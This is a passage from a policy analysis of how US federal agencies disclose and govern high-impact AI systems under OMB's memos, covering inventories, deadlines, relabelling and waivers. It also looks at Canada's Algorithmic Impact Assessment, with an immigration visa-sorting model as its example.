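The most useful disclosure was outside the inventory. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), also part of DHS, used a "Hurricane Score" to predict which people outside detention would abscond. Its inventory entry said that error analysis and monitoring would deal with the risks. In a separate memo, the department's chief AI officer, Eric Hysen, reported that his team had found the algorithm "was not being sufficiently tested for bias in the output". The team then ran more tests and concluded that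 the score showed no demographic bias. Someone who read only the inventory would not have known that the earlier testing was inadequate.

Extensions also limited what the 2024 form revealed. According to the CIO Council's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), OMB had given extra time to 206 of the 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses reported by mid-December. Just Security found no risk information for two DHS social media tools with extensions. Bringing back the disparities field would therefore help only if OMB also required a result.

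Some agencies wrote more in 2024 than they do now. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Friedler said that VA had previously explained how it managed risks and protected veterans from inappropriate uses, and that its 2025 entries had less detail. She acknowledged that VA might be taking the same care without publishing it. Some of the detail may also have been lost because OMB removed some of the boxes.

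### How much AI, and where

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025 and labelled 445 of them high-impact. They put another 110 in a new category for uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but the agency has decided are not, often because the output is not a "principal basis" for any decision.

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* put the increase in reported use cases from 2024 to 2025 at 105%, while FedScoop put it at nearly 70%. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but they start from different counts for 2024. The 105% figure uses 1,757, the total for 37 agencies in Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). The 70% figure is consistent with a starting count of 2,133, the total for 41 agencies in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (dated 23 January 2025).

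The Justice Department seems to explain much of the difference. The number of rights- or safety-impacting uses rose by 124 between the two counts, from 227 to 351, and Justice has exactly 124 in the later count. Nextgov also ranked DHS second to VA, so its data could not have included Justice's entries. The later count is more complete, so 70% is the better figure.

Even the 70% figure overstates the growth in agencies' use of AI. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump came from changes in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects, and not from any major change in use. If NASA is left out of both years, the increase is about 51%. The 3,611 reported uses also include 314 that agencies have retired and 1,479 that they have not yet deployed.

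The total does not count every use of AI. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt, and agencies can group routine uses together, such as drafting documents or writing code. Agencies can also withhold entries for legal reasons, although OMB says avoiding embarrassment is not a good enough reason. AI Analytics counted 24 withheld entries.

The share of uses that agencies consider consequential varies enormously. The figures below come from OMB for 2024 and AI Analytics for 2025.

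| Agency | Rights- or safety-impacting, 2024 | High-impact, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 145 of 229 | 215 of 367 |
| Justice | 124 of 240 | 114 of 314 |
| Homeland Security | 34 of 183 | 55 of 238 |
| Energy | 3 of 79 | 29 of 340 |
| Social Security Administration | 9 of 23 | 9 of 33 |
| Health and Human Services | 4 of 271 | 2 of 447 |
| NASA | 0 of 18 | 1 of 425 |
| All agencies | 351 of 2,133 | 445 of 3,611 |

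Some of this reflects what agencies do. VA runs hospitals, and NASA says most of its AI is still in research. But some of it reflects how officials read the definition. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that two Justice Department offices had listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, but only one called it high-impact. PATTERN predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and officials have used it to help decide who is eligible for early release. Within DHS, ICE marked tools as not high-impact if their output was not the principal basis for a decision, but CBP used the high-impact label while noting that the output was not the "sole basis" for action.

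Brookings also matched just over 1,000 individual uses from one year to the next by agency and name. Among those that agencies had flagged as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at Justice. Eight uses that had not been flagged in 2024 gained the label. The rest of the inventory is harder to track because some agencies publish no identification numbers, so a renamed use looks like a new one. OMB's instructions let agencies delete the ID column from the public version. This makes it hard to hold an agency to a claim about testing, because readers may not be able to find the same system a year later.

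### Blanks and "in progress"

AI Analytics tabulated the answers for all 445 high-impact uses.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

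About 71% of the answers on each safeguard are blank, but agencies only had to answer for deployed systems, and many of these systems were not deployed. VA, for example, has 215 high-impact uses, while MeriTalk reported 138 deployed uses of any kind there. At least 77 of the high-impact uses were therefore not in full operation, and their answers could properly be blank. AI Analytics rightly records a blank as "not stated" rather than "no".

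Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information. This is a fairer comparison, though it counts "in progress" as missing. Agencies also began publishing their inventories in January 2026, before the 3 April deadline for putting the safeguards in place. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reported, for instance, that the FBI had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses. The figures are decent evidence that agencies had a lot left to do that spring, but they don't show how many were breaking the rules.

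The table shows 45 systems with completed testing, but readers can learn little from that answer about what the testing involved. One agency may have tested a model on 50,000 cases and compared error rates by race, while another may have tried a vendor's demonstration for an afternoon, and both would have chosen the same answer. A "yes" on appeals is easier to check, because anyone affected by a decision can try to appeal it if they know AI was involved. The 2024 form asked how agencies told people about the AI, but the 2025 form no longer includes that question.

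### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE officers use to capture a person's face or fingerprints. Government systems then search existing records for a match. DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, the app's entry in the January 2026 inventory, labels it high-impact and gives 20 May 2025 as the date it went into operation.

Eight months after deployment, ICE listed pre-deployment testing as in progress, along with the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, fail-safe and appeal process. In the one free-text field, ICE wrote that it would identify the potential impacts during the impact assessment. The field on operator training contains an answer about "monitoring protocols" that belongs to the previous question. This was probably a copying mistake, but it suggests that nobody read the entry carefully before publishing it.

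It is also unclear what ICE was testing. In the entry, ICE says it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the matching models, which belong to CBP, and refers readers to CBP's entry. The testing in progress may therefore have covered only the app that displays the results. Readers learn that the system uses no demographic variables, but not whether it misidentifies some groups more often than others.

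ICE may still have been complying with OMB's rules in January, because the April deadline had not passed. Its "in progress" entry is more informative than a row of "yes" answers would have been, because ICE admitted that the work was unfinished and gave outsiders something to ask about later.

### A social media tool with an answer about bias

CBP has a tool that searches social media and other public sources for information about travellers. According to DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, CBP has used it since January 2025 and was still testing it a year later. Unlike ICE, CBP commented on bias, saying that the training data came from several groups, with a range of languages and vernaculars, "so as not to cause bias toward a specific demographic".

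That describes what the developer was trying to do, but the entry gives no error rate for any language or group, so a reader can't tell whether the developer succeeded. CBP could have had people check a few hundred posts in each of several languages and reported how often the tool mistranslated them.

CBP lists only one potential harm, that the AI might "mis-label an object". But the tool also translates text and looks for a person's other accounts, phone numbers and email addresses, so it could presumably misread a joke or attach a stranger's account to a traveller. CBP also answered "no" to the question about personally identifiable information. That may be correct, because OMB asks only about information the agency maintains, and the vendor might hold it instead. Few readers would guess this from the answer.

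CBP does make one strong claim, that an officer reviews all results. A single unreviewed result would refute it, but only someone with access to CBP's records could find one. CBP also marked the fail-safe as "not applicable".

### How far to trust the entries

GAO, Congress's audit office, checked the early inventories and found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 15 of the 20 agencies that reported any AI had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some left out required details, such as whether a system was in use or still in planning. Two listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

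GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. DHS sent GAO its 2023 inventory, but GAO found that gaps remained. Nearly two years after the original report, GAO (2025) told a House subcommittee that VA still had not carried out the recommendation. That is worrying because VA has almost half of the high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory.

These findings concern older inventories, and the form has improved since. GAO checked whether the entries were complete and followed the instructions, which is much easier than checking whether an agency's bias testing was any good. But an agency that gets a system's stage of development wrong may get its testing status wrong too. Problems remained in 2025. The Justice Department said its inventory was incomplete, according to MeriTalk. Federal employees told Brookings that some offices had listed ordinary statistical programming languages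 as AI uses while others had not.

### What outsiders have done with the inventories

Despite these faults, the inventories have given outsiders facts that agencies had not otherwise disclosed. The news site 404 Media had already revealed that ICE was using Mobile Fortify, but Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports that the inventory contained the first official confirmation that the app relies on technology from the company NEC. Reporters could also cite the department itself as the source for the fact that ICE was using the app before finishing the safeguards, as FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) did on the day DHS published the inventory.

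The inventories also give the reasons for some labels. DHS listed 46 active uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, nearly as many as the 51 it accepted as high-impact. One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department's reason, quoted by FedScoop, is that the tool's outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions. The claim about address data is falsifiable, since one output containing anything else would refute it. It also gives critics something specific to dispute, because an address can determine whose home officers visit.

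Other agencies publish similar reasons. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* has a column for explaining why each use is not high-impact. OMB could require an explanation for testing too, so that an agency choosing "yes" would have to say what it tested and what it found.

Researchers can also compare versions of an inventory. In a 2025 report, GAO used the 2023 and 2024 inventories to study how selected agencies were adopting generative AI. When DHS revised its inventory in July 2026, the January version was already public, so FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) could identify which safeguard answers the department had filled in and which it had deleted.

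## What agencies did when the federal deadlines passed

Both OMB memos required agencies to stop using any of their most consequential AI systems that lacked the required safeguards by a set date. An agency's claim that it complied is therefore falsifiable, because a single system still running with neither an impact assessment nor a waiver would refute it. Two of these deadlines, 1 December 2024 and 3 April 2026, have now passed, and outsiders can identify only a handful of systems that agencies withdrew around either date.

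### Extensions for nine uses in ten

Before the December 2024 deadline, agencies could ask OMB for up to a year longer to bring a particular system into line with M-24-10. OMB granted extensions for 206 of the 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses that agencies had reported by mid-December. According to the Chief Information Officers Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, agencies most often wanted more time to arrange independent evaluations, mitigate emerging risks and complete impact assessments. OMB considered why they were late, how they would limit the risks in the meantime, and whether switching the AI off would interrupt critical services.

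The worry about interruptions was reasonable. If doctors rely on a tool to read scans, withdrawing it because its paperwork is unfinished could do more harm than leaving it in use for another three months. But the CIO Council's *AI in Action* describes the extensions misleadingly. It states that OMB granted them "in select cases", which few readers would take to mean 91% of the total.

The council reported in the same place that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. If both figures refer to the same 227 uses, at most 45 lacked an assessment and at most 68 lacked an evaluation, so at least 93 of the 206 extended uses had both. Agencies may have finished some of that work after asking for more time, or they may have been late with something else. Appeals are a likely candidate, since fewer than half of the rights-impacting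 uses had a way for people to contest an outcome or opt out.

### What agencies promised in their plans

Agencies did better at the easier task of publishing a plan by September 2024 that explained how they would follow M-24-10. In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) checked whether 266 federal agencies had published plans by 20 October 2024. The team, based mostly at Stanford, reconstructed OMB's template from wording shared by several plans, turned it into 18 criteria, and scored each plan on whether it addressed them. They also interviewed some chief AI officers anonymously.

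Researchers found 42 plans and 13 statements from agencies that they had no covered AI. All 24 major departments and agencies published a plan, five of them a few weeks late. Among those 24 and the 11 other large agencies, 86% complied, compared with 12% for a similar requirement in a 2019 order.

But the plans often lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies, 37 mentioned a board to govern AI, but only 14 explained how the board would achieve its aims. Twenty-five had written guidance on generative AI, 14 had set up safeguards for it and nine described how those safeguards worked. The privacy group EPIC was more critical in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*. Wang and colleagues' data end six weeks before the December deadline, so they are evidence of what agencies intended to do, not of whether anyone tested a model.

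A lack of funding may partly explain why agencies' responses were thin. The Commerce Department called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement, and 65% of agencies had not specifically requested funding for AI in their 2025 budgets.

### A later deadline with no extensions

An agency with a full-year extension would have had to finish by December 2025. But in April 2025, OMB rescinded M-24-10 and gave every agency another 365 days, which moved the deadline to 3 April 2026.

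M-25-21 has no procedure for extensions. A late agency could use the waivers, pilots and "not high-impact" findings described earlier, none of which needs OMB's advance approval. A waiver takes much more work than a "not high-impact" finding, so late agencies would probably relabel AI uses as not high-impact more often than they would grant waivers.

The old extensions also helped outsiders, because an agency that used one in effect publicly admitted that a consequential system was not yet compliant, and the extension had an end date. When an agency relabels a system instead, it removes the system from the list of those that have to comply.

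The second round of plans, due on 30 September 2025, went worse than the first. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 plans. For nine of the two dozen major agencies, it found neither a plan nor the AI strategy that was also due. Some plans may have been late because of the government shutdown that began the day after the deadline, which NASA and the Justice Department mentioned in their replies. All but three of the published plans covered waivers, but no agency said it had approved a waiver.

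### What 28 agencies said in April 2026

After the April deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The answers varied widely (FedScoop, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave the most convincing response. It had filled in all nine risk fields for its 90 deployed high-impact AI uses, which include tools that help staff review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had also retired four other uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. A completed field is only a claim that the agency followed a process, but VA had the most systems to deal with and was willing to withdraw some.

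The Labor Department said it had "paused or discontinued" any use that fell short. It didn't say how many, and its previous inventory had no risk labels, so nobody outside the department can tell which systems it meant. Its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its updated inventory listed the monitoring protocols for that use as in progress and the independent review as not completed. The claim was specific enough for a reporter to check in a few minutes, and it was wrong, at least by OMB's definition of proper guardrails. NASA also said it had "removed" uses that didn't meet the requirements, which could mean it took them out of service or only deleted them from the inventory.

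The State Department retired one high-impact pilot and gave no information about appeals for its two other high-impact uses. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, said it had not needed to terminate anything. Its inventory doesn't sort uses by risk, so readers can't tell whether the deadline applied to any of them.

The Department of Energy relabelled its only two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact. They were Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a related product, Copilot Studio, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with an AI records management system. These changes may well be correct, since someone who drafts emails with Copilot is not usually deciding anything about a person's rights. But the timing is awkward, and Energy did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. EPA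 also had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements. It said its checks were "underway", but by then OMB's rules required it to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer had waived the unmet requirements.

FedScoop found one waiver in use. It covered a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Energy Department stated that its chief AI officer had waived the independent review and told OMB. Yet the department had labelled the tool as not high-impact, in which case it needed no waiver. The statement FedScoop quoted gives no reason for the waiver, although OMB generally requires agencies to publish one. Even an agency with no waivers or "not high-impact" findings must say so publicly under OMB's rules.

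The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept the shutdown as an excuse, because everyone had known the deadline for a year. Later that month, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) described the first year under the new memo as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice".

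### Homeland Security's July revision

DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. By then it had filled in most of the safeguard answers for its high-impact uses, FedScoop reported. DHS may have finished the work by April and been slow to publish it, or it may have run high-impact systems for up to three months when it should have switched them off. Readers can't tell which happened because the inventory form has no field for the date an agency completed each safeguard.

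Several of the other changes made the inventory less informative. CBP moved a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and deleted the safeguard answers it had published. Tom Bowman of CDT thought this might be the most troubling entry, because CBP "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it". OMB asks for those answers only about high-impact systems, which may be why the fields are now empty. But if CBP did test the tool, relabeling it doesn't change that, and leaving the answers in place would have taken no extra work.

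DHS did explain its other downgrade, of the Consular Consolidated Database. Immigration officers use this tool, which includes facial recognition, to screen visa applications for fraud. According to DHS, it works as an advanced search function and its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. Because DHS gave a reason, critics can dispute it, for example by arguing that a false match could get an honest applicant refused.

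ICE had been operating its License Plate Capture and Analysis tool since September 2025. In July 2026 it relabelled the tool as a pilot and deleted every safeguard answer, all of which had read "in progress". The new label could exempt the tool from the minimum practices. However, M-25-21 exempts only pilots of "a proposed AI use case", and a tool that has operated for ten months hardly seems proposed. OMB also presumes that law enforcement use of AI to track private vehicles over time in public places is high-impact. ICE may have cut the tool back to a small trial, or it may have changed only the label. Publishing the number of searches officers ran in each month of 2026 would show which it did.

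Two corrections revealed mistakes in the January inventory. ICE had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as pre-deployment, but the July version gives a start date of June 2025. DHS had listed a Coast Guard system for spotting people in the water as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. Listing a deployed system at an earlier stage can excuse the agency from completing the risk fields. Bowman praised the new translation entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the mitigations, but objected that the tool had been in use for a year before the public inventory said so.

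The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) moved one use the other way, relabelling a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and describing its safeguards. The tool went live on 11 June, after the deadline, so it needed those safeguards from its first day. DHS marked the appeal process as not applicable, which Bowman found inconsistent for a tool that could contribute to someone being stopped from travelling.

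### Withdrawn or relabelled

DHS also retired four uses, including the Coast Guard system. The most important was ICE's Hurricane Score, which had rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five since February 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. This is the clearest withdrawal of a consequential system around the 2026 deadline, but the deadline may not have caused it. DHS had already cleared the score of bias after extra tests, and Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it hadn't helped ICE much.

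ICE also retired an AI résumé screener that it had deployed only in January 2026, during a rapid expansion of its workforce. It had labelled the screener high-impact. A month later, OPM advised agencies that such AI generally isn't high-impact. Given that advice, ICE might have kept the tool and changed the label.

| System | Change | What outsiders can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Four VA uses | Retired or moved to pre-deployment | VA withdrew them, if the entries are accurate |
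| Hurricane Score and résumé screener (ICE) | Retired | ICE withdrew them, but its reasons are unknown |
| Uses that Labor "paused or discontinued" | None visible | Neither how many there were nor what they did |
| Copilot tools (Energy) and records system (EPA) | Relabelled not high-impact | No sign that either agency stopped using them |
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | Relabelled, safeguard answers erased | No sign of withdrawal, and no reason for the new label |
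| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Deployed to pilot, safeguard answers erased | Unclear whether ICE uses it any less |
| AskTSA, which sorted and summarised customer queries | Entry deleted | Unclear whether TSA still uses it |

DHS could have avoided the uncertainty about AskTSA, which it had deployed in December 2024, by keeping the entry and marking it as retired. An agency that has withdrawn a system can make the claim checkable with one line, such as "staff last used this tool on 27 March 2026, and we have closed all accounts", which a single later login would refute.

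### A fraud pilot that was missing from the inventory

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, reported no high-impact AI. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* says that the agency published no AI inventories from 2021 to 2024 and produced its first, listing seven uses, in March 2026. Yet FedScoop reported that SBA had deployed a machine-learning tool against fraud in pandemic loans by 2021 and has since discontinued it. In May 2026, GAO recommended that SBA establish procedures for meeting its reporting duties.

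In January 2026, SBA signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, but it left the pilot out of the March inventory. The agency's inspector general, an independent watchdog inside SBA, objected in an advisory made public on 28 September (Report 26-15). According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the inspector general's office believed the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact. SBA managers told the office it did not, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

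Fraud detection is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, so the dispute is over whether the model's output is a principal basis for any decision or action. The inspector general seems to have the better case. SBA's best argument would be that the software only supplies leads, and that investigators and prosecutors need their own evidence before they act. That argument is fairly persuasive about a conviction but much less so about the decision to investigate, which can be serious enough for a small business. SBA (2026) also said in July, when it announced that it was formalising the pilot, that the software would support criminal enforcement and help to recover money.

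SBA could test its position by counting how many borrowers the model had flagged before investigators opened a case. If investigators opened 500 cases in a year and the model had already flagged 480 of the borrowers, SBA's claim that the output is not a principal basis for investigating people would be very hard to defend. If the model had flagged only 60, the claim would be much easier to defend. Friedler prefers a simpler question, and told FedScoop that it is much easier to decide whether AI is "part of the decision-making process". That test would clearly cover SBA's pilot, but it would also cover many trivial tools.

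Calling the project a pilot would not have justified leaving it out of the inventory either, because agencies have to report pilots. The inspector general also found that SBA had not convened its AI governance board and had no process for identifying high-impact uses. SBA agreed to all six of the advisory's recommendations, including one to develop a better process. Its agreement doesn't settle the dispute, since SBA could follow a better process and still conclude that the pilot isn't high-impact.

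### Tests without documents at the IRS

On the same day, the inspector general who oversees the IRS published an audit of its AI. IRS managers said they had checked the quality of the data behind their AI systems. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the auditors looked at five cases and found documents describing the testing procedures for one and no testing documentation for the other four.

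The managers may be telling the truth about all five, but "we checked the data" is a very weak assurance claim, and without documents even an auditor with access to the agency's files can't confirm it. The managers acknowledged that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk, and the auditors concluded that the managers had not made documentation a priority. The IRS says it has since adopted standard procedures.

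The agency also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks in some cases. Read literally, M-25-21 required the IRS to stop using any high-impact system that had neither an assessment nor a waiver in April.

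Staff cuts may be part of the explanation. In March 2026, GAO found that the IRS no longer had enough skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools, and that its AI inventory was incomplete. GAO also found that 65 of the 126 active uses the IRS had recorded by June 2025 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt from publication as research, so outsiders can't identify what the inventory is missing.

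### Who can make an agency comply

OMB has the most direct authority. It can ask an agency at any time to show that it has implemented the minimum practices. But the only consequence M-25-21 sets for failure is that the agency must stop using the AI, and the agency itself is responsible for doing so. As of early December 2026, no agency or official is publicly known to have been penalized for missing either deadline, and OMB is not publicly known to have ordered any agency to switch off a system. OMB may have applied pressure privately, and this may have led to some of the spring's changes.

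Each agency's chief AI officer oversees compliance and can revoke waivers or overrule a finding that a system isn't high-impact. The officer must also promote the use of AI. Wang and colleagues found that 71 of the 80 chief AI officers they could identify held another senior post, most often chief information officer. Some officers defended the arrangement as sensible for small agencies, where the work might not fill a full-time job. But it means that the person judging whether a system is safe enough may also run the office that bought it.

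Inspectors general can't order an agency to do anything, but they can read its files and question its staff, so they are well placed to check process claims. Both September audits found problems that nobody could have found in an inventory. GAO has similar access on behalf of Congress, although its checks are sometimes narrower. In February it found that the January DHS inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), but ICE had listed a working translation tool in that inventory as not yet deployed.

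Federal agencies already have many AI rules and overseers. GAO has counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten oversight and advisory groups in the executive branch alone.

Congress can hold hearings, change the law and withhold money. After GAO's report on SBA, the House Small Business Committee advanced a bill requiring the agency to report on its AI every year. SBA was already legally required to publish an annual inventory and had missed several years, so another reporting requirement may not achieve much unless Congress attaches a consequence.

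The public can't enforce M-25-21, which OMB says in a footnote "does not create rights or obligations for the public". If an agency suspends someone's benefits because of a faulty model, that person can't use the memo to sue over a missing test. They may have a claim under other laws, such as those on discrimination or fair procedure, but they would have to show that the agency treated them unlawfully, and they may not know that AI was involved.

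OMB could give outsiders a larger role without creating a right to sue by requiring agencies to publish the date each system met each minimum practice. Anyone could then compare those dates with the date the system went live.

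## Impact assessments and algorithm registers in Canada, the UK, the Netherlands and the EU

A US agency can avoid the federal safeguards if it finds that an AI output is not the principal basis for a decision. Canadian departments have much less room for that argument because their rules apply to any system that "makes or supports decisions at any point in the decision-making process", even when an officer takes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Canadian officials also have to rate how consequential a system is with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, rather than choose the rating themselves. The score determines which safeguards apply.

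Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run, launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019. New systems have had to comply since April 2020.

### From answers to an impact level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about a system's risks and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce them. Each answer earns points. The table gives the maximum for each area of risk, along with invented scores for the benefits agency whose model suspends payments.

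| Area of risk | Questions | Maximum points | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 31 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 96 |

The agency's 96 points are 57% of the maximum, which puts the invented model in Level III (high impact). Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) covers 26% to 50%, Level III covers 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) covers scores above 75%.

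The mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points, can change that, because a department that earns at least 80% of the points has its risk score reduced by 15%. With 61 mitigation points the agency stays at Level III, but a 62nd would lower its risk score to 81.6, or 48%, and move the model to Level II. At Level III a human must make the final decision and the department's most senior official must approve the launch. Neither rule applies at Level II. A single mitigation point can therefore determine whether a human has to make the final decision, and answers about consultation alone are worth up to 10.

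The weights also produce some odd results. A system that scored the maximum for its impact on people and for the type of decision, and zero elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. A system with the maximum for data risks and no effect on anyone would have 55 points and also be at Level II. Neither case is realistic, because real systems pick up points in several areas, but the first system would need about 27 more points before the rules required a human decision.

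A bigger problem is that the Secretariat tells officials to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department that has never checked whether its system works worse for disabled clients could get a lower risk score than one that checked and found that it does.

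### The duties at each level

The table follows the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in June 2025.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias testing before launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
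| Human makes the final decision | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

From Level II upwards, departments must also carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the Canadian government's standard method for considering how a policy affects different groups.

Bias testing is the only duty in the table that stays the same at every level. The duty is to develop "processes" so that the data and the model "are tested for unintended biases" before launch. The Treasury Board doesn't specify a measure, margin or sample size, say which groups to compare, or ask departments to publish what they find. It does make them publish information about how effective and efficient a system is, so a department has to report whether its visa model saves time but not whether the model treats nationalities differently. The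 US rules have the same imbalance.

Peer review partly makes up for this. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* has reviewers check the questionnaire answers against the evidence, confirm the impact level and look at the department's evidence of bias testing. If they find discrepancies that affect the assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. The department must then publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes live. Publication is a clear improvement on US practice, where the internal reviewer's comments are kept on file rather than published.

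But the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, and the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest that the department itself must manage. Reviewers also assess documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so the review is a good check on whether a test took place but a weaker one on whether its result is right. For example, a reviewer who reads that two groups' error rates differ by 1 percentage point can ask how the department calculated the figure, but may never recalculate it.

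### A visa model with "moderate" impact

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a model to sort visitor visa applications from people overseas. According to Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027*, models like this have sped up more than 7 million routine cases across temporary and permanent residence. IRCC first released its assessment of the visitor-visa model in January 2022, and the *Open Government Portal* records a change to it in January 2025.

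*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment and its accompanying peer review. The model sorts applications into tiers by complexity. For some of the simplest, it also approves the applicant's eligibility automatically, and an officer then checks for any other reason to refuse entry. Officers decide every refusal, and they don't see the model's rules or its analysis of the case.

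The model uses personal information from several sources, which adds to the risk in the data section. But IRCC also gave low-risk answers, saying that the model's workings are not hard to explain and that it has "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms. The overall result was Level II, which on the current scale is a score of roughly 44 to 84 out of 169 after any discount. If IRCC earned the 15% discount, the risks it declared could have totalled as many as 99 points, enough for Level III without the discount.

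Some of IRCC's statements are easy to falsify. One automated refusal would disprove the claim that the model makes only positive decisions, and a screenshot of officers' software showing a risk tier would disprove the claim that they don't see the model's analysis. However, only someone with access to IRCC's systems could check these claims.

The claim that the model is easy to explain also has some outside support. The reviewers, from Canada's National Research Council, found that it was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits that a person can follow, and praised its transparency. An applicant might still disagree, because IRCC gives little detail on which personal facts the model uses or how it defines complexity.

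"Little to no impact" is much harder to test. IRCC justified it by pointing out that the model only sorts and approves applications, which assumes that a model can't harm people unless it refuses them. Suppose 1,000 eligible people apply from each of two countries, and the model approves 700 from the first and 300 from the second. The model refuses nobody, but 700 people from the second country must wait for an officer to assess them, compared with 300 from the first. If an officer takes six months longer than the model, some of them could lose a job or miss a family wedding.

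Das and colleagues found that waiting mattered a lot to applicants. They collected about 3,200 posts from Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, about 5% of which belonged to clusters specifically about visitor visas. One woman wanted her parents with her for the birth of her child and worried that another refusal would hurt their chances later. Others compared waits of 270 and 400 days. These posts show that a delay can do real harm, but not that the model caused one. The writers were not a representative sample of applicants, and none of them could see how the model had sorted their case.

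IRCC could settle much of this by publishing a table showing, for each large nationality, how many people either the model or an officer found eligible and the share of them the model approved automatically. It could then state the largest gap it considers acceptable. There may be good reasons for a gap, since immigration law treats nationalities differently in some respects, but nobody outside the department knows how big it is. IRCC describes a process for testing bias, but Das and colleagues note that the assessment repeatedly lists documents on such testing as not public.

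The reviewers also endorsed retraining the model every three months, which is a sensible way to keep up with changes in who applies. But each bias test then covers only one quarter's model, so IRCC would need to repeat it about four times a year.

### The 2025 amendments

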